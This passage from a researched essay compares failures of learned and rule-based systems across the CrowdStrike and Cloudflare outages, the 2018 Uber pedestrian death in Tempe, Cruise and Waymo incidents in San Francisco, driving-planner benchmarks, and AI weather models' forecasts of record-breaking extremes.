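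Another Cloudflare outage, 17 days after the first, supports much of this argument. On 5 December 2025, the company was increasing the amount of each request that its firewall could inspect from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so engineers turned it off with a "killswitch" for disabling rules. They had used the killswitch before, but never on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. The program skipped the rule as intended, then tried to read the results the rule would have produced.

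Cloudflare (2025) reported that this mistake had gone unnoticed for many years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. This time the older proxy failed and the newer one, which had crashed in November, did not. Within three weeks, Cloudflare had similar faults in code that loaded inputs for a learned model and in code that ran written rules, so the outages are poor evidence that either type of system is more prone to such faults.

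The need for constant updates is part of what makes these systems vulnerable. Delaying an update by a week for more testing is usually fine for a salary program, but it may cause a detector to miss new attacks. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare had therefore both built a fast route for detection updates, with fewer safeguards than their route for new software. CrowdStrike classed its rules as configuration data, not code. Microsoft's certification tests covered each new version of CrowdStrike's sensor with the rules current at the time, but not later rules. Cloudflare released new software first to employees and then to growing shares of customers, but its configuration changes reached the whole network in seconds.

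New data can make old code do something it has never done before, so it was a mistake to treat data as safer than code. The first specific pattern in field 21 and the first feature file with more than 200 entries were both novel conditions for the code that read them. Patriot's clock error at Dhahran also came from a hidden assumption about a number.

The type of system may also affect whether people can notice a problem. A person wrote the CrowdStrike rule, and a reviewer who knew that the code supplied only 20 values could have spotted the mistake. A query generated Cloudflare's feature file every five minutes, too often for anyone to read each version. Learned systems tend to depend on automatically produced data, so they particularly need automatic checks on it, such as one that blocks any file much longer than the previous one. Raising the proxy's limit to 500 features without such a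 check might have made matters worse, because the model might have run on duplicated inputs and returned wrong scores without reporting an error.

### Checks, staged release and fallbacks

CrowdStrike's analysis, dated 6 August 2024, listed a fix for each gap it had found. Three of them dealt directly with the mismatch.

| Missing check | Fix | Date given by CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code supply as many values as the template defines? | Check when building the sensor | In use from 27 July |
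| Is the sensor reading past the end of its list? | Bounds check on each computer | Added 25 July, general release due by 9 August |
| Does a rule use more fields than the code supplies? | New check in the Content Validator | Due by 19 August |

CrowdStrike temporarily set the Content Validator to allow only wildcards in field 21. It also began testing every field with a specific pattern and testing every new rule before release.

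These checks address a type of fault that the company already knew about. Staged release can also limit the damage from unforeseen faults. The company sends an update to a few machines, watches them, and continues only if they keep working. CrowdStrike (2024) had promised this in July, starting with a small "canary" group. If the company had stopped after sending the faulty file to 1% of the 8.5 million devices, about 85,000 would have crashed.

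Those crashes would have appeared quickly, because pipe activity triggered them. An hour-long trial would not have revealed a slow-building error like the one in Patriot's clock, and it might not reveal a rule that misses attacks. A longer trial also delays the new protection for other customers. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) argues that any change can break a system, but that engineers cannot treat every change the same and will sometimes misjudge the risk. Cloudflare judged that it rarely needs near-instant changes. Its *Code Orange* (2025), a repair plan published on 19 December, promises to release configuration in stages, as the company already did with software.

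The plan also included safe defaults for when a server receives an unusable file. Under the procedures that Cloudflare later adopted, the server keeps using the last good version. If there is none, it either lets traffic through with reduced checks ("fail open") or blocks it ("fail closed"), depending on the service. Failing open keeps websites available but lets in more bots, and an attacker who learned how to trigger the fault could use it to turn off the filter. Bounds checks can involve a similar trade-off. If a check makes a sensor skip a faulty rule instead of crashing, the computer keeps running without that rule's protection, and nobody will know unless the sensor reports that it skipped the rule.

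### Did the companies carry out the fixes?

The public evidence on CrowdStrike comes mostly from the company. Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike vice president, told a House subcommittee that the company now released Rapid Response Content gradually to increasingly large groups, SecurityWeek reported. A year after the outage, CRN Asia's *CrowdStrike CEO* described further changes, including more customer control over updates and a feature that puts a computer into safe mode when it keeps crashing. An outside review supported CrowdStrike's conclusion that attackers could not exploit the original bug, but that finding does not cover how well staged release works.

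Microsoft has since tried to limit the damage that any security product can do. According to OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (2026), it announced on 17 November 2026 the general availability of a platform that lets these products move critical protections out of the kernel, and CrowdStrike is among the partners. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* cautions that vendors will not all switch at once, and that a product outside the kernel can still freeze or apply the wrong rules.

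Cloudflare has published more about its repairs, including its setbacks. It believed the changes it had promised after the November outage would have helped in December, but it had not finished them by then. On 20 February 2026, a change made as part of the repair plan caused another outage. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that engineers were automating the removal of customers' blocks of internet addresses, a risky manual task. The new program was meant to request only the blocks awaiting deletion, but it left a value blank, so the server returned every block.

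The program withdrew the blocks gradually, so an engineer was able to stop it after about 1,100 of 4,306. Recovery was not complete until about six hours after the outage began, partly because the planned system for quickly restoring an earlier state was not yet in use.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced on 1 May that the work was complete, a month after the target date. According to the company, a new tool called Snapstone releases configuration changes in stages and reverses them automatically if problems appear. Cloudflare also wrote that "in most cases" its internal configuration changes no longer reach the whole network instantly, and that a repeat of the November error would affect only a small percentage of traffic.

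Cloudflare has continued to have smaller faults. In June 2026, Tech Times reported a 20-minute hardware failure in Dallas and a certificate error that returned days after Cloudflare fixed it. In September, IBTimes Australia's *Cloudflare Down?* (2026) cited a tracker that counted 76 outages across 49 components in 30 days, but Cloudflare denied any significant disruption. Neither article describes another global outage caused by a configuration file. That is only weak evidence that the repairs worked, because Cloudflare had gone more than six years before November 2025 without an outage that stopped most of its core traffic.

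## Driverless cars, where learned perception meets hand-written rules

In a driverless car, learned parts and hand-written parts pass information to each other many times a second, and each relies on assumptions about what it will receive. In CrowdStrike's update, a mismatch between a rule that used 21 values and code that supplied 20 crashed computers. A subtler mismatch contributed to a death in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test car detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but it kept reclassifying her and each time discarded the record of her movement. Two later cases in San Francisco involved fallbacks. A Cruise car pulled over with an injured woman underneath it, and Waymo cars blocked streets during a power cut while they waited for remote staff to respond.

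### How the work is divided

In the 2018 conference talk *Inside a Self-driving Uber*, Ranney described the software that Uber was then developing. Three stages of that software matter most here.

| Stage | What it does | How engineers built it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Combines laser, radar and camera data into a list of objects, each with a type and a track | Mostly learned models |
| Prediction | Estimates where each object will be over the next several seconds | Hand-coded algorithms and learned models |
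| Planning | Chooses a path that avoids those positions | Enforces traffic laws, speed limits and turn restrictions |

A control stage then turns the path into steering, braking and acceleration. The car also carries a detailed 3D map, and people have checked that the traffic laws recorded on it are correct.

This arrangement uses learning where nobody can write adequate rules, such as for recognising a pedestrian in laser scanner data, and uses rules where the law already supplies them. Someone has to write a missing traffic rule, whereas engineers can correct a perception error by retraining the model on more examples. Ranney described test cars that passed too close to people getting out of parked cars. The software had detected the people but not the open doors. Engineers labelled more images of doors, retrained the model and replayed the same recordings, and the new version left enough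 room.

Some developers have since moved to end-to-end learning, in which one large network turns sensor data directly into a path or steering commands. Tesla adopted this approach for city streets in 2024, and the British company Wayve has built its whole system around it. But Waymo's cars still had an explicit provision for dark traffic signals in December 2025, and a procedure for asking a person for help. An end-to-end network may have no separate label to pass from one stage to the next, so the Tempe error could not occur in the same form. But investigators would also lose the record of labels they used to reconstruct that crash.

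### 5.6 seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's software was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane of a road with a 45 mph limit. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. Streetlights lit the road. An operator employed by Uber sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

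The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, reconstructed the crash from the car's own data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains how the software predicted an object's path. The software first labelled the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The label determined a likely goal, which for a vehicle in a traffic lane was generally to continue along that lane. The software then combined the goal with the object's tracking history, the list of places where the sensors had already detected it.

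Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier history. It gave no goal to an object labelled "other", treated it as stationary, and ignored it as a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path. It also gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, though it could predict that they would cross if it labelled them as pedestrians continuously and so had a record of their speed.

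The table shows what happened on the night of the crash. The first label came from radar and the rest from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
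| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The woman was walking steadily across the road, but until the last 1.5 seconds the software predicted that she would stay out of the car's lane. Each time it changed her label, it had no history of her movement under the new label and treated her as stationary. Once a label had lasted long enough for a history to build up, the software assumed she would travel along the lane beside the car, as a vehicle or bicycle would.

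The lost history mattered because even two recorded positions can be enough to predict a person's movement. Suppose someone walks sideways at 1.5 metres a second. Two positions recorded half a second apart are 0.75 metres apart, which is enough to estimate the speed and predict that the person will be 4.5 metres further across in three seconds, more than the width of a lane. A program that keeps only the latest position predicts no movement, however many times it has detected the person before.

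At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman, whom it had classified as a stationary object partly in the car's lane. By 1.2 seconds, it had reclassified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and there was no longer room to steer around her.

### The second without braking

The software now classed the situation as an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as any situation in which avoiding a collision would require a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, or would require the deceleration to change faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Engineers call this rate of change jerk, and a low limit on it makes a car's braking build up gently.

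In an emergency, the software began one second of "action suppression", during which it did not brake. It used that time to check whether the hazard was real and to look for another path. The delay also gave the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the hazard remained after the second had passed, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, even if hard braking would have made the impact less severe, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually.

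Uber had added the delay because it feared false alarms. Braking hard for a nonexistent hazard can itself cause a crash. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, although the NTSB did not attribute these to false alarms. Like the designers of Patriot and the writers of Snort's signatures, Uber had to choose between the risk of missing a threat and the risk of reacting to a harmless event.

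The alert in Tempe sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

The one-second delay was not the only obstacle. The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what would have happened if the software had braked at once but kept to its own limits:

time to build up to full permitted braking = 7/5 = 1.4 seconds

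speed lost in 1.2 seconds = ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or about 8 mph

speed at impact ≈ 43 − 8 = 35 mph

Without the delay, the car would still have hit the woman at about 35 mph, because the jerk limit would have kept it from reaching full braking in time. Uber later raised that limit from 5 to 20. With the higher limit and the same maximum deceleration, the car would have hit her at about 27 mph. Both estimates ignore any lag in the brakes. They suggest that the late prediction did more harm than the delay, because 1.2 seconds before impact the car could do little within the software's limits.

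### Which parts were learned and which were written

The NTSB did not separate the software's learned parts from its hand-written ones. Based on Ranney's general description of the system, the unstable labels probably came from learned models. People designed the system to discard the history, treat unknown objects as stationary, assign pedestrians no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, and wait one second before braking.

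The poor labelling might not have been fatal if the software had kept the woman's earlier positions each time her label changed, because it would then have had a record of her moving steadily towards the car's lane. If the label had been "pedestrian" throughout, the software could have predicted her path from her speed, even without a rule for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The failure required both unstable labels and a design that relied on stable ones, and a learned classifier is least likely to produce stable labels when its input is unfamiliar.

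A person pushing a bicycle is a new combination of familiar things. The sensors on Uber's car detected the woman anyway, and "other" was an appropriate label for something the classifier could not identify. Many classifiers have no such option. The problem was that Uber's software then treated anything labeled "other" as if it could not move. A more cautious default would assume that an unidentified object might go anywhere a person could.

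Uber knew that people crossed the road away from crosswalks. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators said they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and operator training included motorised dummies that stepped into the road. Yet the software did not account for this behaviour, and the NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed this known limitation.

Uber changed the software before it resumed testing in December 2018. The new version kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked in an emergency without the delay, even if braking could only reduce the force of a crash. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, a version from September 2018 correctly labelled the woman from 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Both the labelling and the rules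 had improved, so it is unclear from this result which change mattered more.

A simpler system might also have prevented the death. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its own software was driving. Both companies said that the two sets of radar could interfere, and that the brakes had no way of prioritising one of two conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British centre, also repeated the crash on a test track with a dummy. The standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and left Volvo's system on.

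### The operator as the last safeguard

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and prevent the crash.

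The board listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes. The company originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It cut this to one in the autumn of 2017, after a new tablet made recording easier. Uber rarely reviewed video from the cameras facing the operators, although it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018.

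Studies cited by the NTSB also predict this kind of lapse. They show that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and are less likely to notice a failure when the system rarely fails. A fallback that depends on a person's attention therefore tends to weaken as the rest of the system improves. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Patriot crews had also learned to rely on software that was usually right, though they at least received an alert before they had to decide.

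### A Cruise car pulls over

Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, was running cars without anyone in the driver's seat by 2023, so its fallbacks had to work automatically. On 2 October that year, in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her.

The engineering firm Exponent investigated the accident for Cruise, and IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* summarises its findings. Before the first collision, the Cruise car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car. After hitting her, it misclassified the impact as a side collision, so it pulled over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. Fortune (2024) reported that the car did stop at first, then began pulling over with the woman pinned underneath and dragged her 20 feet (about 6 metres), causing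 severe injuries.

Pulling over is a reasonable response to many minor collisions, because a car left in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But it is safe only if nobody is under the car, a condition that a human driver would hardly think to state. Lenat and Feigenbaum's skin-disease program had a similar gap when it diagnosed measles in a rusty car. In the Cruise case, the software had been tracking a pedestrian just ahead until the impact, which was evidence that someone might be under the car.

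The remedy is much the same whether learned or hand-written code misclassified the impact. Better classification would have prevented this error, but some collisions will always be unlike those the developers prepared for. A rule that keeps the car still after any contact with a person would be safer when the classification is wrong, though the car would sometimes block a lane unnecessarily.

Most of what is public about the crash comes from investigators paid by Cruise. Koopman (2024) based his analysis on Exponent's redacted report and a companion report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Smith (2024) pointed out that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. The finding that the car misclassified the impact is easier to trust than one that cleared the company would be. There was good reason for outside scrutiny. Cruise acknowledged that California had suspended its driverless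 permits partly because the company failed to disclose the dragging when it met with officials the morning after the crash.

### Waymo and a city of dark signals

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its driverless taxis have instructions to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they may first ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The company had added these checks early in its deployment as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages.

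The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed, and cars waited in the road for answers. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reported that Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Both figures may count the same events, since one car can stall more than once.

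A made-up example shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day the cars send two requests a minute and get answers almost immediately. In a power cut they send 60 a minute. The backlog then grows by 20 a minute, and after half an hour 600 cars are waiting. A car joining the queue at that point will wait 15 minutes, even though the workers are as fast and accurate as before and no car has made a mistake about a traffic signal.

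Waymo's engineers were familiar with individual dark signals, but the number of them at the same time was a novel condition, a shift in how often an input occurs. The checks had an unstated limit, like Cloudflare's maximum of 200 features, but here the limit was the number of people available to answer. The Android malware detectors that referred uncertain files to an analyst had a similar problem when the files changed. A fallback to human help needs enough spare capacity to handle many requests at once.

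The power cut may also have weakened the fallback by cutting cars' connection to remote staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage knocked out cellular networks too. Waymo, however, attributed the delays to the surge in requests.

According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve stopped cars manually in at least 63 cases, and at least three cars directly hindered the emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo's telephone line for emergency crews was also overloaded. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes a city official who said that dispatchers had called it 31 times, and reports that in at least one case emergency staff waited 53 minutes for an answer. According to Axios' *Waymo stays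 mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a Waymo representative gave the state regulator a milder account, saying that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That fairly describes the staffing, but the software also determined when a car sent a request for help and where it waited. A stopped car is safe in a parking space but may be dangerous in the middle of a junction. The Cruise car had made the opposite error two years earlier, by moving when it should have stayed still.

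A Waymo manager told the city hearing in March 2026 that the company could now alert its whole fleet to a regional outage, so cars at dark signals would not need to contact remote staff. This should prevent the same backlog of requests, but it also removes a check that Waymo once thought necessary and relies more on the cars' own decisions at the junctions where traffic is least orderly. Other sudden surges in requests, for example after an earthquake, could still overload the staff. That risk is hard for outsiders to assess because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it had for each car.

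### Why accidents give no failure rate

These cases explain how particular combinations of parts failed, but they don't show whether learned or hand-written parts fail more often. Calculating failure rates would require counting the occasions when nothing went wrong, which accident investigators have no reason to do. Cars running the Tempe software had presumably encountered other people crossing the road, and their operators had sometimes braked for them, but those encounters produced no accident reports.

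A single death is too few to estimate a death rate precisely, even when the number of trips is roughly known. Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles if every trip was complete. One death in that distance gives a 95% confidence interval from one death per 22 million miles to one per 100,000 miles. The calculation also exaggerates the danger because it uses the one route with a known death. The rate also reflects the software and its operators together, since the operators prevented some crashes that the software would have caused.

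Investigators also see only one design in each accident. Simulators can test different software on the same road with the same pedestrian, but nobody can recreate those exact conditions with real cars.

### Written and learned planners in the same traffic

The 2023 nuPlan contest compared planners on recorded traffic from four cities. Each planner received the map and the positions of surrounding road users, then drove a simulated car for several seconds. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), by Daniel Dauner and colleagues, describes the winning entry.

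The core of their entry is a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed. It finds the centre line of the lane that leads to the destination and generates 15 possible paths by combining five target speeds with three positions across the lane. A formula from traffic research sets the distance to the car ahead. The planner simulates a few seconds of each path, assuming that other road users keep their speed and direction. It then scores the paths for safety, progress and comfort, and follows the best one. If even that path would soon lead to a collision, the planner brakes.

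The team compared it with a small neural network, PDM-Open, and with a hybrid of the two. The scores run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Type | Driving, other traffic replays its recording | Driving, other traffic reacts | Predicting the human driver's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 93 | 92 | 42 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 50 | 54 | 86 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Hybrid | 93 | 92 | 84 |

The network was much better than the rules at predicting what a human driver had done, but much worse at driving. In the prediction test, the network's errors don't affect the car's position, because the recorded car continues on its original path. When the network drives, a small error moves the car to a slightly unfamiliar position, where the next error may be larger. The network also had no information about other road users, so its driving score is not typical of learned planners. The hybrid drove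 exactly as well as the rules because the rules controlled the first two seconds of its path. The network adjusted only the later part, which the planner replaced before the car got there.

The result favours rules less than it seems to. The planner scored its candidate paths by measures very similar to the contest's, which gave it an advantage that no planner has on a real road. Most nuPlan situations are also routine, such as following another car or waiting at a light.

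In 2024, Marcel Hallgarten, a member of the winning team, and other colleagues tested planners on rarer situations using interPlan, a benchmark that alters nuPlan recordings to add roadworks, crash sites, pedestrians who step into the road away from a crossing, and parked vehicles that block the lane. Neither the rule-based planners nor the learned ones could drive through these situations safely. A planner like PDM-Closed considers only paths close to the centre of one lane, so when that lane is blocked, it can only stop behind the obstacle. The best results came from a hybrid in which a language model chose the manoeuvre and a rule-based planner carried it out.

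Learned planners had improved by 2025. Yinan Zheng and colleagues trained one that generates paths with a diffusion model, the method behind many image generators. On a set of difficult nuPlan situations, it outscored PDM-Closed when the other traffic repeated its recorded movements, but not when the traffic reacted. With a rule-based step added to refine its paths, it outscored PDM-Closed in both tests. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PDM-Closed, because the set's creators chose the situations in which that planner did worst.

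### What the simulators leave out

In all these tests, the planner receives a list of objects with stable labels, so the chain of errors in Tempe, which began with labels that kept changing, could not arise. A planner that discards an object's history whenever its label changes would lose no points for doing so. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash had a similar limitation because it assumed ideal sensors.

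Replayed traffic has a different problem, which is that it cannot react to the simulated car. Ranney showed the Uber conference audience a simulation in which new software decided to stop and the recorded cars behind drove through the simulated one, because the road ahead had been clear in the recording. Programmed traffic can react, but someone has to write its behaviour. A jaywalker steps out in a simulator only if a programmer thought to include one, and Uber's engineers had not accounted for jaywalkers in the car's own software.

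Realistic scenes are also slow to make. Ranney said building them took the skills of a video-game level designer, so Uber generated many of its scenes from labelled recordings and varied the speeds and positions of the people and cars in them. Engineers could then test many versions of situations the fleet had already encountered, but somebody still had to think up new kinds of situations.

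## Forecasting record-breaking weather with physics and with learned models

Meteorologists can test physics-based and learned models on the same real weather, whereas simulated traffic leaves out much of what happens on real roads. Both kinds of model forecast the whole globe from similar starting data, and anyone can check the forecasts within days. In April 2026, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reported in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that learned models did worse than a physics-based one when heat, cold or wind broke local records. By October, other studies had shown that part of this result came from the choice of models and scoring method. The clearest evidence that a learned model can fail to extrapolate comes from a different experiment, in which researchers removed strong tropical cyclones from the training data.

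### Two ways to calculate tomorrow's weather

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and stores the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity of each cell. The laws of motion and the conservation of mass and energy determine how fast each value is changing. The computer multiplies each rate by a time step of a few minutes, adds the result to the old value, and repeats. One part of the calculation covers the heat that wind carries:

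temperature change = wind speed × temperature rise per metre upwind × time step

Suppose a town is at 33 °C, the wind blows at 10 metres per second, and the air gets 1 °C warmer with every 100 kilometres upwind. In ten minutes the air moves 6 kilometres and the town warms by 0.06 °C. After a day, or 144 of these ten-minute steps, the town reaches 41.6 °C if nothing else changes. Even if the town's previous record was 40 °C, the same equation applies above that temperature, which is why physical laws allow a model to extrapolate.

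Such models also contain approximations, because many clouds and most turbulence are smaller than a grid cell. Modellers represent them with simplified formulas and tune the constants to match observations. Those constants may be wrong in unfamiliar conditions, even though the laws of motion still hold.

A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network M, which calculates the next state of the atmosphere from the current state x(t):

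x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ)

The parameters θ come from decades of past weather. For a five-day forecast, the computer applies M 20 times and feeds each output back in as the next input. FourCastNet, an early model of this kind, uses 20 atmospheric variables. Once trained, learned models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based ones, according to Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*

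Most developers of learned weather models train them on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ERA5 combines observations with a physics-based model, so a network trained on it learns some physics indirectly. But the usual training does not force the network's output to obey any physical law.

### The records of 2020

Zhang and colleagues defined a record separately for each grid cell s and calendar month m:

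r(s, m) = highest ERA5 value in cell s during month m, 1979–2017

A temperature above r(s, m) is a heat record. Because the threshold is specific to the month, 39 °C can be a July record in a place that has reached 41 °C in August. Wind records are defined the same way, and a cold record is a temperature below the lowest value for that place and month. The researchers did not update the thresholds after each new record, because the models had not been retrained either, so one long heatwave could produce many records in the same grid cell.

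Over land outside Antarctica, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. With 244,450 land cells and two readings a day, about 0.09% of temperature readings were heat records. An average over all readings therefore hardly reflects how well a model forecasts heat records.

The team compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. It also tested versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather set up for daily forecasting. Across all the 2020 data, every learned model except Pangu-Weather beat HRES on temperature at most lead times, and all of them beat it on wind. On record-breaking weather alone, HRES beat every learned model at almost all lead times. Its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead and shrank beyond five days. The results for 2018 followed the same pattern.

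The learned models usually underestimated how hot, cold or windy record-breaking weather would be. They also forecast too few records. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. HRES had nearly constant errors for cold records and only a mild tendency to underestimate heat and wind.

Zhang and colleagues wrote that the learned models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in the training data. A hard cap at 40 °C would make a forecast 1 °C too low on a day of 41 °C and 5 °C too low on a day of 45 °C. A soft cap lets forecasts exceed the old record, but they still fall further short as the weather becomes more extreme. The team attributed this to the models interpolating between past weather patterns, whereas physical laws set no such limit.

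The version of GraphCast that made the 2020 forecasts was trained on data up to 2019, so its training data already included some values above the 1979–2017 records, which complicates that explanation.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on days when a record occurred can favor a forecaster who exaggerates over an honest one. A forecaster who predicts a record every day will do well on those days, and the many false alarms on other days will not count. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

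Zhang and colleagues used several controls for this problem. They reported errors on all days as well as on record days. They also compared precision and recall, which together account for false alarms and misses, and found that HRES had better precision at the same recall. They then selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, using only those in which both HRES and the operational GraphCast predicted a record. HRES still had smaller errors in this much smaller set of cases.

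Zhang also co-authored a later study that reached a more qualified conclusion. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested HRES and three learned models on the records set in 2022. The table shows the results for heat, with forecasts from one to ten days ahead combined.

| Model | Heat records missed | Forecast heat records that did not occur | Records forecast per record observed |
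|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES missed the fewest records, but about two-thirds of the heat records it forecast never happened. When the researchers scored forecasts only for records that occurred, HRES generally beat the learned models, as in the April study. When they used a score that also counted false alarms, HRES did considerably worse than all three learned models at longer lead times. That score penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, but a city that opens cooling centres might prefer to penalise misses more heavily.

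Biegert and colleagues also measured separately how much information each model's forecasts contained and how well their stated values matched reality. The forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, although Pangu-Weather's contained the least. Most of the difference in scores came from miscalibration, because HRES predicted records too often and the learned models predicted them too rarely. A forecasting service can partly correct miscalibration by using past errors to adjust each forecast.

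The training method explains much of the learned models' tendency to make less extreme forecasts. Developers usually train them to minimise squared error, and the average of the possible outcomes minimises it. HRES instead calculates one possible course of the weather, which may be more extreme than the average.

Even a perfect forecast of the average will look too low if researchers examine only the days that turned out to be extreme. In a made-up example, temperatures on many similar days follow a bell curve with an average of 39 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. The old record is 41 °C, and the model correctly forecasts the average every time.

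| Days counted | Average temperature on those days | Forecast too low by |
|---|---|---|
| All records (above 41 °C) | 42.1 °C | 3.1 °C |
| Record broken by more than 2 °C | 43.7 °C | 4.7 °C |
| Record broken by more than 4 °C | 45.6 °C | 6.6 °C |

The error grows almost in a straight line, even though this model has no cap and makes the best possible forecast of the average. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) made this argument about the April study in *Beyond the record*. The learned models may still have had a cap, but the straight line alone is not evidence of one.

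Van Velthoven and colleagues also repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid. The April study had compared the learned models' forecasts with ERA5 but HRES forecasts with ECMWF's own analysis of the weather, a common practice meant to be fair to both. When they instead compared every two-day forecast with ERA5, all three learned models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records. When they used ECMWF's analysis for every forecast, HRES had smaller errors than the learned models. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records whichever dataset they used, so the evidence of a weakness in these learned models is firmer for wind than for temperature.

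### Newer models that forecast a range of outcomes

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi date from 2023 and each give a single forecast. Newer learned models produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts of different possible outcomes. If 15 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the forecast probability of a record is 30%. Centres that use physics-based models have long produced ensembles. Zhang and colleagues expected learned ensembles to have similar trouble with records to the single-forecast models, because they use the same training data.

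Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, tested that expectation on heat in 2022. They compared two learned ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. One of their measures was the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if a record occurs and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if a record occurs and 0.09 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The average covers all days, so both misses and false alarms count.

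In forecasts made three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based ensemble's Brier score for heat records by 24%, and WeatherGen by 21%. Between 39% and 45% of the observed records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded every member of the physics-based forecast made only 12 hours earlier, while the learned models assigned substantial probability to values near the actual temperature.

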